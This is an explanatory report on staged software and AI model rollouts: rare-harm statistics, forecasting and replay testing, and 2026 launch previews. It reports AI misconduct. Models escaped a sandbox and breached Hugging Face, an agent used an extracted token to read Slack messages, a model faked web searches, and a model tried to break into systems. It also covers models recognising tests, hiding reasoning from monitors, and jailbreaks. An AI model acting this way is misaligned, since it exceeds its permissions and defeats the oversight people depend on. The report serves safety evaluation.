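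Harm can continue even after a fix is ready. As Microsoft's servers came back, waiting email programs overwhelmed them and they failed again, so engineers had to take groups of servers out of service, repair them and return them in large batches, sometimes more than half of a region. Google had a milder version of this problem in its largest regions, where restarting programs all accessed the same database at once. It switched off the faulty code within 40 minutes but needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to restore one region. The usual error-budget arithmetic assumes that harm stops when engineers roll back, so it would have badly underestimated both outages.

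### How often does staging fail?

Outsiders can't tell from these companies' post-mortems what share of bad releases their staged rollouts catch. A company has to explain an outage that its customers noticed, but it rarely publishes anything about a release that a canary stopped. Microsoft's figures for its Gandalf system are an exception. Four famous outages could occur under a process that catches nearly every bad release or under one that catches few.

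Google found that configuration changes caused its outages almost as often as new program versions did, but without the number of changes of each kind, we can't tell which is riskier per change. In 2019 Cloudflare's fast system was distributing about 350 configuration changes a second, or 30 million a day, many of them made by customers adjusting their own sites. Very few of those can have caused a global outage, so the fast system may well be safer per change than the staged one. But when Cloudflare uses it to send a bad change to the whole network, everyone is affected at once, and there is no early stage at which to stop the change.

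The companies also already knew what the fault was when they made their claims about what staging would have prevented. These claims are believable for the failures at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare, because the machines broke almost as soon as the bad data arrived, and a canary that received the same data would have broken too. But Microsoft's servers ran the faulty code for over three months before they failed, which is longer than any canary lasts.

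## What can a small group of early users reveal?

Microsoft's email fault stayed hidden for months because the conditions that triggered it had not yet occurred together. Many other faults stay hidden because they are rare and the first group of users is small.

### Zero cases among 5,000 users

Suppose a harm strikes each user with probability *p*, independently of everyone else. Each user escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* users escape it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one case is therefore

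1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a harm affects one user in a million, a preview with 5,000 users has a 0.5 percent chance of producing a case. With a million users, the chance is 63 percent, and it takes about three million to reach 95 percent. For the same reason, it takes many miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is safe.

If none of the *n* users in a preview experiences a particular harm, the company can still estimate an upper bound on the harm's rate, *p*. By convention, this is the rate at which the preview would have had only a 5 percent chance of producing no cases. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 5,000 users, the upper bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent. At that rate, a release to 100 million people would lead to 60,000 cases.

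The bound is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. The bound is higher for any smaller group within the preview. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, applies the rule separately to age groups and to men and women. If 200 of the 5,000 users are teenagers and none of them is harmed, the harm could still affect up to 1.5 percent of teenagers.

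The rule holds only if somebody notices every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the company learns of only one case in ten, its 5,000 users provide only as much evidence as 500 would if every case were noticed, and the bound rises to 600,000 cases among 100 million.

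Counting cases is not enough when a harm also happens without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. The researchers expected about 16 of them to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a control group. Some people will have a mental health crisis during a chatbot preview whatever the chatbot does, and without a control group the company can't tell whether the chatbot contributed.

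A preview can reveal more than its number of users suggests, because when a fault depends on the conversation and not on the person, *n* is the number of conversations. If 5,000 people each have 20 conversations a day for two weeks, they have 1.4 million in total, enough for a 75 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault. A preview is therefore much better at revealing defects in the software than harms that depend on who is using it.

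### What drug trials miss

Drug regulators have worked with these limits for decades. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, the phase 3 trials that provide most of the safety data before approval have 300 to 3,000 participants and last one to four years. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for "orphan" medicines, which mostly treat rare diseases, and 9,772 for vaccines. If none of 1,787 people experiences a particular harm, regulators can rule out only that it affects more than about one in 600.

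Few participants in drug trials take the drug for long. For long-term treatments, an international guideline asks for 1,000 people in total to have taken the drug, but only 100 of them for a year. It gives no reason for these numbers. A side effect that appears in none of those 100 people could still affect 3 percent of long-term patients.

A preview with 5,000 users involves more people than the trials of a typical drug, but it is a weaker test. Trial staff follow up every patient and usually have a control group, whereas preview users report a problem only if they recognise it and decide to write in.

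Even so, trials miss a lot. According to *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, 53 of the 185 new medicines that the EU approved between 2001 and 2010 later received a safety warning or left the market in at least one of four countries.

A trial can be too small to confirm a rare side effect. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, reached the US market in 1998. A few infants in its trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The excess was not statistically significant, but it prompted officials to add a search term for the condition to the national system for reporting vaccine side effects. They suspended the vaccine's use less than a year after its introduction, following 15 reports of the condition (*Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*). The risk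 turned out to be roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants.

Merck was then developing a rival vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it did not carry the same risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which took four years and enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites. Half the infants received a placebo. Intussusception is so rare that, if the vaccine did not raise the risk, the planners expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants in the weeks after each dose. With eight cases, the vaccine would have passed only if no more than four of them were in the vaccine group.

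RotaTeq passed Merck's trial, but *Childhood Intussusception* reports that wider use later revealed one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in some countries, both for RotaTeq and for a competitor. At that rate, less than one extra case would be expected among the roughly 35,000 infants vaccinated in the trial. The trial was designed to be large enough to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but it had no realistic chance of finding one five or ten times smaller.

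### Forecasting from near misses

Unlike vaccine makers, AI developers can put the same question to a model thousands of times. A model might refuse a request for dangerous instructions on the first try but give a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this rate the request's elicitation probability. Developers can use it to measure how close a model came to failing, even if it never failed during the test.

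Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. It has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of requests that score above *ψ*.
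4. Extend the line to the point where *S*(*ψ*) = 1/*n*. The score there is the forecast for the most dangerous request among *n*.

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three known patterns. The straight line is right for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which the researchers assume applies.

They can then estimate the chance that at least one of the *n* requests gets a harmful answer, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This is the earlier formula with a different probability for each request. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when each request is unlikely to get a harmful answer, because many small probabilities add up.

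To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small sets of requests to forecast the results for large ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to the whole sample instead of just the top ten.

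Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and counted any that contained a telltale word. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the sample size, so 1,000 test requests can support forecasts for up to a million. Popular models handle billions of requests a day. The researchers expect the line to stay straight at that scale, but checking would require generating billions of requests. They also assume that the test requests resemble those real users will send. The method can't find a harm that nobody has thought of, because somebody has to define the harmful behaviour before measuring its probability.

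### Replaying recorded traffic

Engineers can also try a new version on real requests without exposing anyone to it. The old version answers the user, and the new version gets a copy of the request. Engineers then compare the new version's answers with the old ones or throw them away. Google calls this teeing. It gives a realistic mix of requests, but it can mislead if the two versions share stored data. For example, if the old version has just saved an answer in a shared cache, the new version will find it there and look faster than it is.

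OpenAI tests unreleased models on recorded conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent chats from users who allow this, strips out identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Other AI models then check the new replies for misbehaviour. Users never see these replies, so the test works as a stage of the rollout that exposes nobody to the new model.

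In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and compared them with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed substantially, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that earlier models had handled badly.

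The assumption that rates would stay the same was harder to improve on. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and no better on the preregistered measure of overall accuracy. It did better where rates had changed a lot, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases, and those cases matter most in deciding whether to release a model. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live product.

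Replay makes *n* large, but by the same detection formula, a replay of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to replay because an unreleased model with access to live systems might delete real files. OpenAI therefore has another AI model imitate the tools' responses. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks (0.063 percent), compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour meant actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly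 object to. In one task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

The gap between 34 and 73 is too wide to be due to chance. The monitor gave neither model a flag at the highest severity, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. But by the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks are compatible with up to 55 such actions per million tasks, assuming the monitor would recognise every one.

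OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites the replay to support its claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects drawing such conclusions from counts of flags on mundane tasks. The objection is right about rare and deliberate misconduct, because 54,218 office tasks are a small and mundane sample for detecting it. But the replay is decent evidence that Astra oversteps its instructions less often than Sol in everyday work at OpenAI, though the system card warns against reading the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

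### When a model can recognise a test

Unlike a vaccine, which works the same way inside a trial as outside it, an AI model might behave differently in a test if it can tell the test from real use. Clean results from a test that the model has recognised are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, however many there are.

Replay was partly meant to make tests harder for models to recognise, and for chat it seems to work. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1 percent of the replayed ones and 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests. It labelled 99 to 100 percent of conventional evaluations as tests, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

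The results for agents are less reassuring. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The imitation tools may have revealed that the tasks were tests. A judge model shown a real record and a replayed one side by side mistook the replay for the real one 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart.

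OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model's reasoning had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but it excludes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran Astra through six artificial scenarios and found explicit awareness of testing in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

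A preview with real users largely avoids this problem because the tasks are real. Developers therefore have reason to keep a small live stage even after a very large replay.

### What more users would not reveal

Some harms, most obviously those that take time to appear, would escape a preview even with millions of users. Between 2011 and 2020, the FDA gave 52 new cancer drugs accelerated approval, which is based on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of them were later subject to a safety action, usually a new warning, and that the median time to the first was 2.2 years. More patients would have revealed rare side effects sooner, but not those that were slow to develop.

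Early users may also differ from later ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free use of ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. These forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat conversations were both older and from volunteers, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. A larger sample of WildChat conversations would not have corrected either difference.

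Attackers may ignore a product until it offers something worth stealing. In the spring of 2016, investors put about $150 million into The DAO, a fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June an attacker used a flaw in the program to divert roughly a third of the money. A trial run with a few hundred dollars in the fund would have given a thief little reason to look for the flaw. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, and they acknowledge that real attackers may. Companies can partly compensate by paying people to attack the product before launch.

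Other effects appear only at scale. Microsoft's Exchange outage could cascade only because every server had the defect. If only a few servers had it, the others could have absorbed their traffic, and engineers would have seen a few broken machines instead of a collapse.

Finally, some harms don't appear in the company's own data. RotaShield's side effect was discovered because people reported sick infants to a national system, and a record of doses given would not have revealed it. Similarly, if someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and ends up in hospital, the chatbot's log may contain the advice but not the hospital visit. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, chats with attached files and the "temporary" chats that users choose for privacy. In the conversations they replayed, the graders judged only the model's last reply.

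## How do AI companies stage a launch, and are the previews getting shorter?

A preview with real users can reveal faults that replayed conversations miss, so it matters who takes part and how long it lasts. AI companies usually give a new model to their own staff first, then to outside testers, selected partners, paying users and finally everyone.

OpenAI took GPT-5.6, its main release of summer 2026, through most of this sequence. Its researchers used the model for debugging and running experiments, IT Brief UK reports. Outside specialists attacked its safeguards (red teaming). On June 26 the company opened a limited preview for "a small group of trusted partners", as OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models* (2026) reports that there were roughly 20. On July 9, paying ChatGPT users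 got Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, in a rollout that took about 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). Developers also got it through the API, which lets their own programs call the model.

"General availability" often means only that anyone can pay for the product. OpenAI, for example, has not fully completed the last stage of its rollout. In August it made Luna, the smallest model, the default for free users, but its help pages still list Sol as unavailable to them.

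The official dates also leave out some early use. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath AI, who had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months" when the preview was 12 days old.

### The risks of the internal stage

Internal use may not be the safest stage, even though the users are few and the company can switch the model off at any time. An AI agent working inside a company may have passwords, source code and access to the machines that train the next model, and few customers would give it that much access. Researchers also switch off safeguards on purpose to measure what a model could do without them.

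In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Axios mentioned the incident when it covered the next launch in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

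OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports retrospective tests and concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the models were more dangerous to outsiders during testing than they would have been after release to customers. Hugging Face was not a customer or a tester, so keeping the first group of users small did nothing to protect it.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting one of them on August 28. It also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting security systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of runs that simulated the original test. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never tried. This is encouraging, but outside evaluators found that Astra often recognised when they were testing it.

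### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general policy iterative deployment. It releases successive AI systems to the public so that it and society can learn from each before the next. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and write rules. If a company instead developed powerful AI in secret and released it all at once, nobody outside the company would have had any practice dealing with it.

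The other argument for staging a launch is that the developer learns from it. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that its staff had worried a great deal about political disinformation from GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but the misuse they found also included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They probably could not have ranked these risks correctly through laboratory testing alone.

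In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, and so had treated weak systems, such as its 2019 model GPT-2, with caution out of proportion to their power. It now expected a continuous series of systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later left OpenAI, objected to this history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so Brundage considered it an early case of iterative deployment. Brundage feared that the new account would make people look alarmist unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Brundage seems to be right about the facts of the release.

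The policy depends on each system being similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. Records of chatbot spam are little help in predicting the risks of a model that can break into well-defended computers on its own. Many of the people who bear the risk, such as victims of fraud committed with a chatbot's help, don't use the systems themselves, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to take part.

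The pace of releases is a further difficulty for Altman's argument about institutions. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). Six weeks is plenty of time for a developer to learn from use, but far too short for schools or courts to respond, so iterative deployment at this speed helps developers learn much more than it helps society adapt.

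These objections count more against short intervals between releases than against releasing in steps. They don't make secret development look better, since anyone who rejects iterative deployment still has to explain how a company would discover misuse it hasn't imagined.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), fearing its use for fake news, impersonation and spam. It instead published a version with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not take it back, so the stages limited the power of the available model rather than the number of users.

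OpenAI used the intervals between releases for research. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The final release therefore added little to what people could already do. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95 percent of the time, and it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own replica of the full model, so a longer delay would have offered less protection than it seemed to.

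OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could monitor how developers used the model and revoke their access. Developers needed OpenAI's approval to use GPT-3 from June 2020 until November 2021. In those 17 months, the company trained versions that followed instructions better and built a free filter for harmful text.

The 2022 launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 came closest to a canary release. About 400 people had access first: 200 employees, a few dozen researchers, 10 artists and 165 friends of the company. From May, OpenAI added up to 1,000 people a week. After users had made three million images, it reported that its automatic systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images downloaded or shared, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30 percent of those flags. In July it changed the system to show a wider variety of people when a request didn't describe them,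 and began inviting a million people from the waitlist. It dropped the waitlist in September.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview", but anyone could sign up, and a million people did within five days. The underlying model was close to ones that developers could already use through the API, so the danger seemed familiar. But the free chat page was new, and it brought in a far larger and less expert group of users than the API had.

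GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting it, with help from more than 50 outside experts. ChatGPT subscribers got it on the day of the announcement, March 14, 2023. Developers had to join a waitlist until July because OpenAI was limiting access to match its computing capacity. Microsoft revealed on launch day that its Bing chatbot had already been running on GPT-4, so the model had reached the public five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

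### The launches of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. It limited access to partners, including Apple and Nvidia, through Project Glasswing, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their own software first. Anthropic said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

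On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes product manager Dianne Penn, who attributed the timing to Anthropic "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Nolan also notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, which gives it another motive but doesn't refute Penn's explanation.

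Anthropic took those nine weeks to offer everyone a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, though people often treat them as the length of the preview itself. The public never got Mythos Preview but a later model, Fable 5. *The Batch*, in *Behold Mythos!*, describes Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, as updates of Mythos Preview. Techopedia reports that Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 worldwide until July 1, after a US government directive.

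The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI limited it at the US government's request and gave the government the partners' names. OpenAI called this process a "short-term step" that should not become the default. It also cited uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities as a reason for a phased release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the model, and that the administration then approved the broad launch. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI began expanding the preview globally two days before that launch.

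GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. OpenAI first opened it to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defence, so that they could deal with vulnerabilities (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Other paying customers were to get it "in the coming days". The wider rollout began the next day with Business and Pro customers, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. The cheaper Plus plan got it that day too, but only in the agent products Work and Codex (Notebookcheck, *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*). About a week after launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* also listed the API.

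A one-day head start is far too short for finding and repairing flaws in a large organisation's software. OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cyber abilities with a small group of testers for longer, and without that restriction the staging would make little sense as a safety measure. A spokesperson said computing capacity was also a reason for the staging. Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI promised paying customers one extra reset of their usage limit for each day they had waited. That delay lasted only a few days, and compensating customers in the same way for a delay of several months would be expensive.

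The November launches had no announced preview. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users on November 9, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic had split version 5.1 the same way around the start of September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to both paying users and developers on November 17 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

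Google uses the word "preview" differently. In November 2025 it gave Gemini 3 Pro that label for developers, although anyone could use the model from the first day. It held back Deep Think, however, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, so that safety testers could try it first. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan got Deep Think 16 days after the model's release.

### Are the intervals shrinking?

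In the table, a launch counts as having a preview only if the company announced a period of limited access. General availability includes paid products.

| Model | First limited access | General availability | Gap | First group | Stated reason for the gap | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb. 14, 2019 (smallest version) | Nov. 5, 2019 (full version) | 264 days | Anyone, for the smallest version | Fake news, impersonation, spam | No strong evidence of misuse |
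| GPT-3 | June 11, 2020 | Nov. 18, 2021 | 525 days | Approved developers | Misuse | Progress on safeguards |
| DALL-E 2 | April 6, 2022 | Sept. 28, 2022 | 175 days | About 400 people | Misuse and bias | Better filters and monitoring |
| ChatGPT | None | Nov. 30, 2022 | 0 days | Anyone | – | – |
| GPT-4, for developers | March 14, 2023 | July 6, 2023 | 114 days | Developers from a waitlist | Computing capacity | More capacity |
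| Gemini 3 Pro | None | Nov. 18, 2025 (labelled a preview) | 0 days | Anyone | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Early April 2026 | June 9, 2026 | About 9 weeks | Glasswing partners | Cyberattacks | Safeguards that Anthropic judged sufficient |
| GPT-5.5 | None | April 23, 2026 | 0 days | Paying users | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 days | About 20 partners | Government request, cyber abilities | Government testing and approval |
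| Fable 5.1 | None | About Sept. 1, 2026 | 0 days | All eligible users | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept. 3, 2026 | From Sept. 4, 2026 | 1 day | Daybreak organisations | Cyber abilities, computing capacity | OpenAI had promised access within days |
| Fable 5.2 | None | Nov. 9, 2026 | 0 days | All eligible users | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | None | Nov. 17, 2026 | 0 days | Paying users and developers | – | – |

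Previews are much shorter than they were before ChatGPT. The three earliest gaps in the table lasted between six and 17 months, and OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as the reason for all three. Every gap in 2026 was shorter than three months.

The decline in previews was uneven, though. ChatGPT had no limited preview in 2022, and by 2025 immediate release was normal. 9to5Mac lists a run of OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and the company put them straight into ChatGPT, apart from specialised versions such as the restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber. Free users sometimes waited a little longer than paying ones, as they did for GPT-5.2, according to TestingCatalog. Of the seven 2026 launches in the table, four had no preview, or five if Fable 5 counts as a new model. Limited previews returned that year for a few models with strong cyber abilities.

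Those cases are too few to show that previews are getting shorter. The gaps fell from nine weeks to 13 days to one day, but three different numbers in random order would fall steadily one time in six. The two companies also had different reasons for waiting. Anthropic waited until it trusted its safeguards, while OpenAI waited for the government in June and partly for computing capacity in September. That leaves only one gap in 2026 that a company attributed wholly to safety.

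A shortage of computers can still protect people by keeping the first group of users small. But a stage limited by computer supply ends when the company has enough machines, whether or not anyone has learned anything. The end of the GPT-5.6 preview depended on an approval, and OpenAI had published no error rate or other threshold that the model had to meet. Engineers running a canary release normally choose such a threshold before they start.

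The length of a preview also doesn't reflect the precautions a company takes before anyone outside uses the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, so the one-day preview understates how long it held the model back. GPT-4 went to subscribers without a preview, but it had been in testing for seven months. The limited stage has grown longer for the version of Anthropic's technology with fewer safeguards. In November, seven months after Mythos Preview, organisations still had to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

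The pace of releases partly explains why previews are getting shorter. OpenAI introduced Astra 69 days after it opened the GPT-5.6 preview, so the preview took up almost a fifth of GPT-5.6's time as the company's newest model. If the preview had lasted as long as DALL-E 2's, it would have continued past the releases of both Astra and GPT-6.2. A short preview is therefore an understandable business decision, but it leaves little time for delayed harms to appear.

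### What companies report having learned

OpenAI said one purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview was to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still work without needless blocks and delays. Fortune (2026) reports that after the launch, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with US officials, but did not detail them. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) also reports the remark.

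OpenAI's published numbers don't show what changed between the preview's opening on June 26 and the general release on July 9. At the general release, OpenAI cited about 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated attacks against the safeguards, but it had already given that figure when the preview opened. It also said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but that doesn't compare the release with the preview.

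If the 20 partners each had 100 employees who each had 20 conversations a day with the model, they would have had 520,000 conversations in 13 days. That would give them about a 41 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, which is good for so small a group. But the way staff at vetted organisations use the model is poor evidence of how a teenager or a criminal would use it.

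The main change Anthropic reported between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 was a new set of safeguards, which its staff and outside testers attacked before release. But the Glasswing partners had been using a different model with a different purpose, so their weeks of experience were weak evidence of how well Fable's restrictions would work for the public.

One of those restrictions made Fable 5 give worse answers, without notifying users, when they asked for help building advanced AI. Anthropic had disclosed this in a long technical document, but developers were furious, and the company quickly changed the system to notify users whenever it refuses or hands over a request. Penn had expected some harmless requests to be blocked at first, and told Nolan that Anthropic was improving the safeguards "post-launch". Anthropic later updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, substantially reducing false alarms,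 according to an announcement on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Anthropic made both corrections after general availability, so the whole customer base served as the test group.

OpenAI made the improvements it reported for Astra before the model's first outside release. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, inputs meant to get a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the new checks would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it intended, and planned to adjust them once people were using the model. Limited access lasted a single day, which left almost no time to adjust the checks before the wider release.

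According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026), people with early access to GPT-6.2 complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. The changes may well have improved the models. But if Sottiaux is right, those reviewers did not test the version that customers received, and any outsider who did had at most four days to test it before launch.

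## How is a single dangerous capability held back after launch?

A company can release a model to everyone at once and still withhold one of its capabilities. That capability then gets its own staged rollout, which may continue for months after the launch. AI companies now do this mainly for capabilities that could help someone attack computer systems or make biological weapons.

### Six ways to withhold a capability

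The simplest way is to leave the feature out of the product, so that users can't jailbreak it. In late 2022 OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company used it for the preset voices in its products, but let only a small group of partners clone other voices, and only with the speaker's consent. When OpenAI announced this preview in March 2024, it had not decided whether to release the tool widely, and it still hadn't decided a year later. It eventually offered custom voices to selected business customers, who had to supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. But other companies were already selling voice cloning, so OpenAI's restrictions kept only its own version away from fraudsters.

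Developers can't cleanly remove most dangerous capabilities, because a model that can find a software flaw in order to fix it can also find one to attack. They can train the model to refuse instead. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld image input from almost everyone except users of Be My Eyes, an app for blind people. One worry was that GPT-4 could recognise some people from their faces. OpenAI trained the model to decline, and in September it reported that the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone. The company then opened image input to paying users and kept the refusal in place. For a time, some blind users had been unable to get any description of faces from the app.

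A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads the exchange and blocks the main model when it detects a risky request or answer. Engineers can retrain it without changing the main model, so they can tighten or loosen it in weeks. It sometimes blocks harmless exchanges and lets risky ones through, and an attacker may be able to trick it.

The company can also send a blocked request to a weaker model, so the user gets that model's answer instead of a refusal. This is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill.

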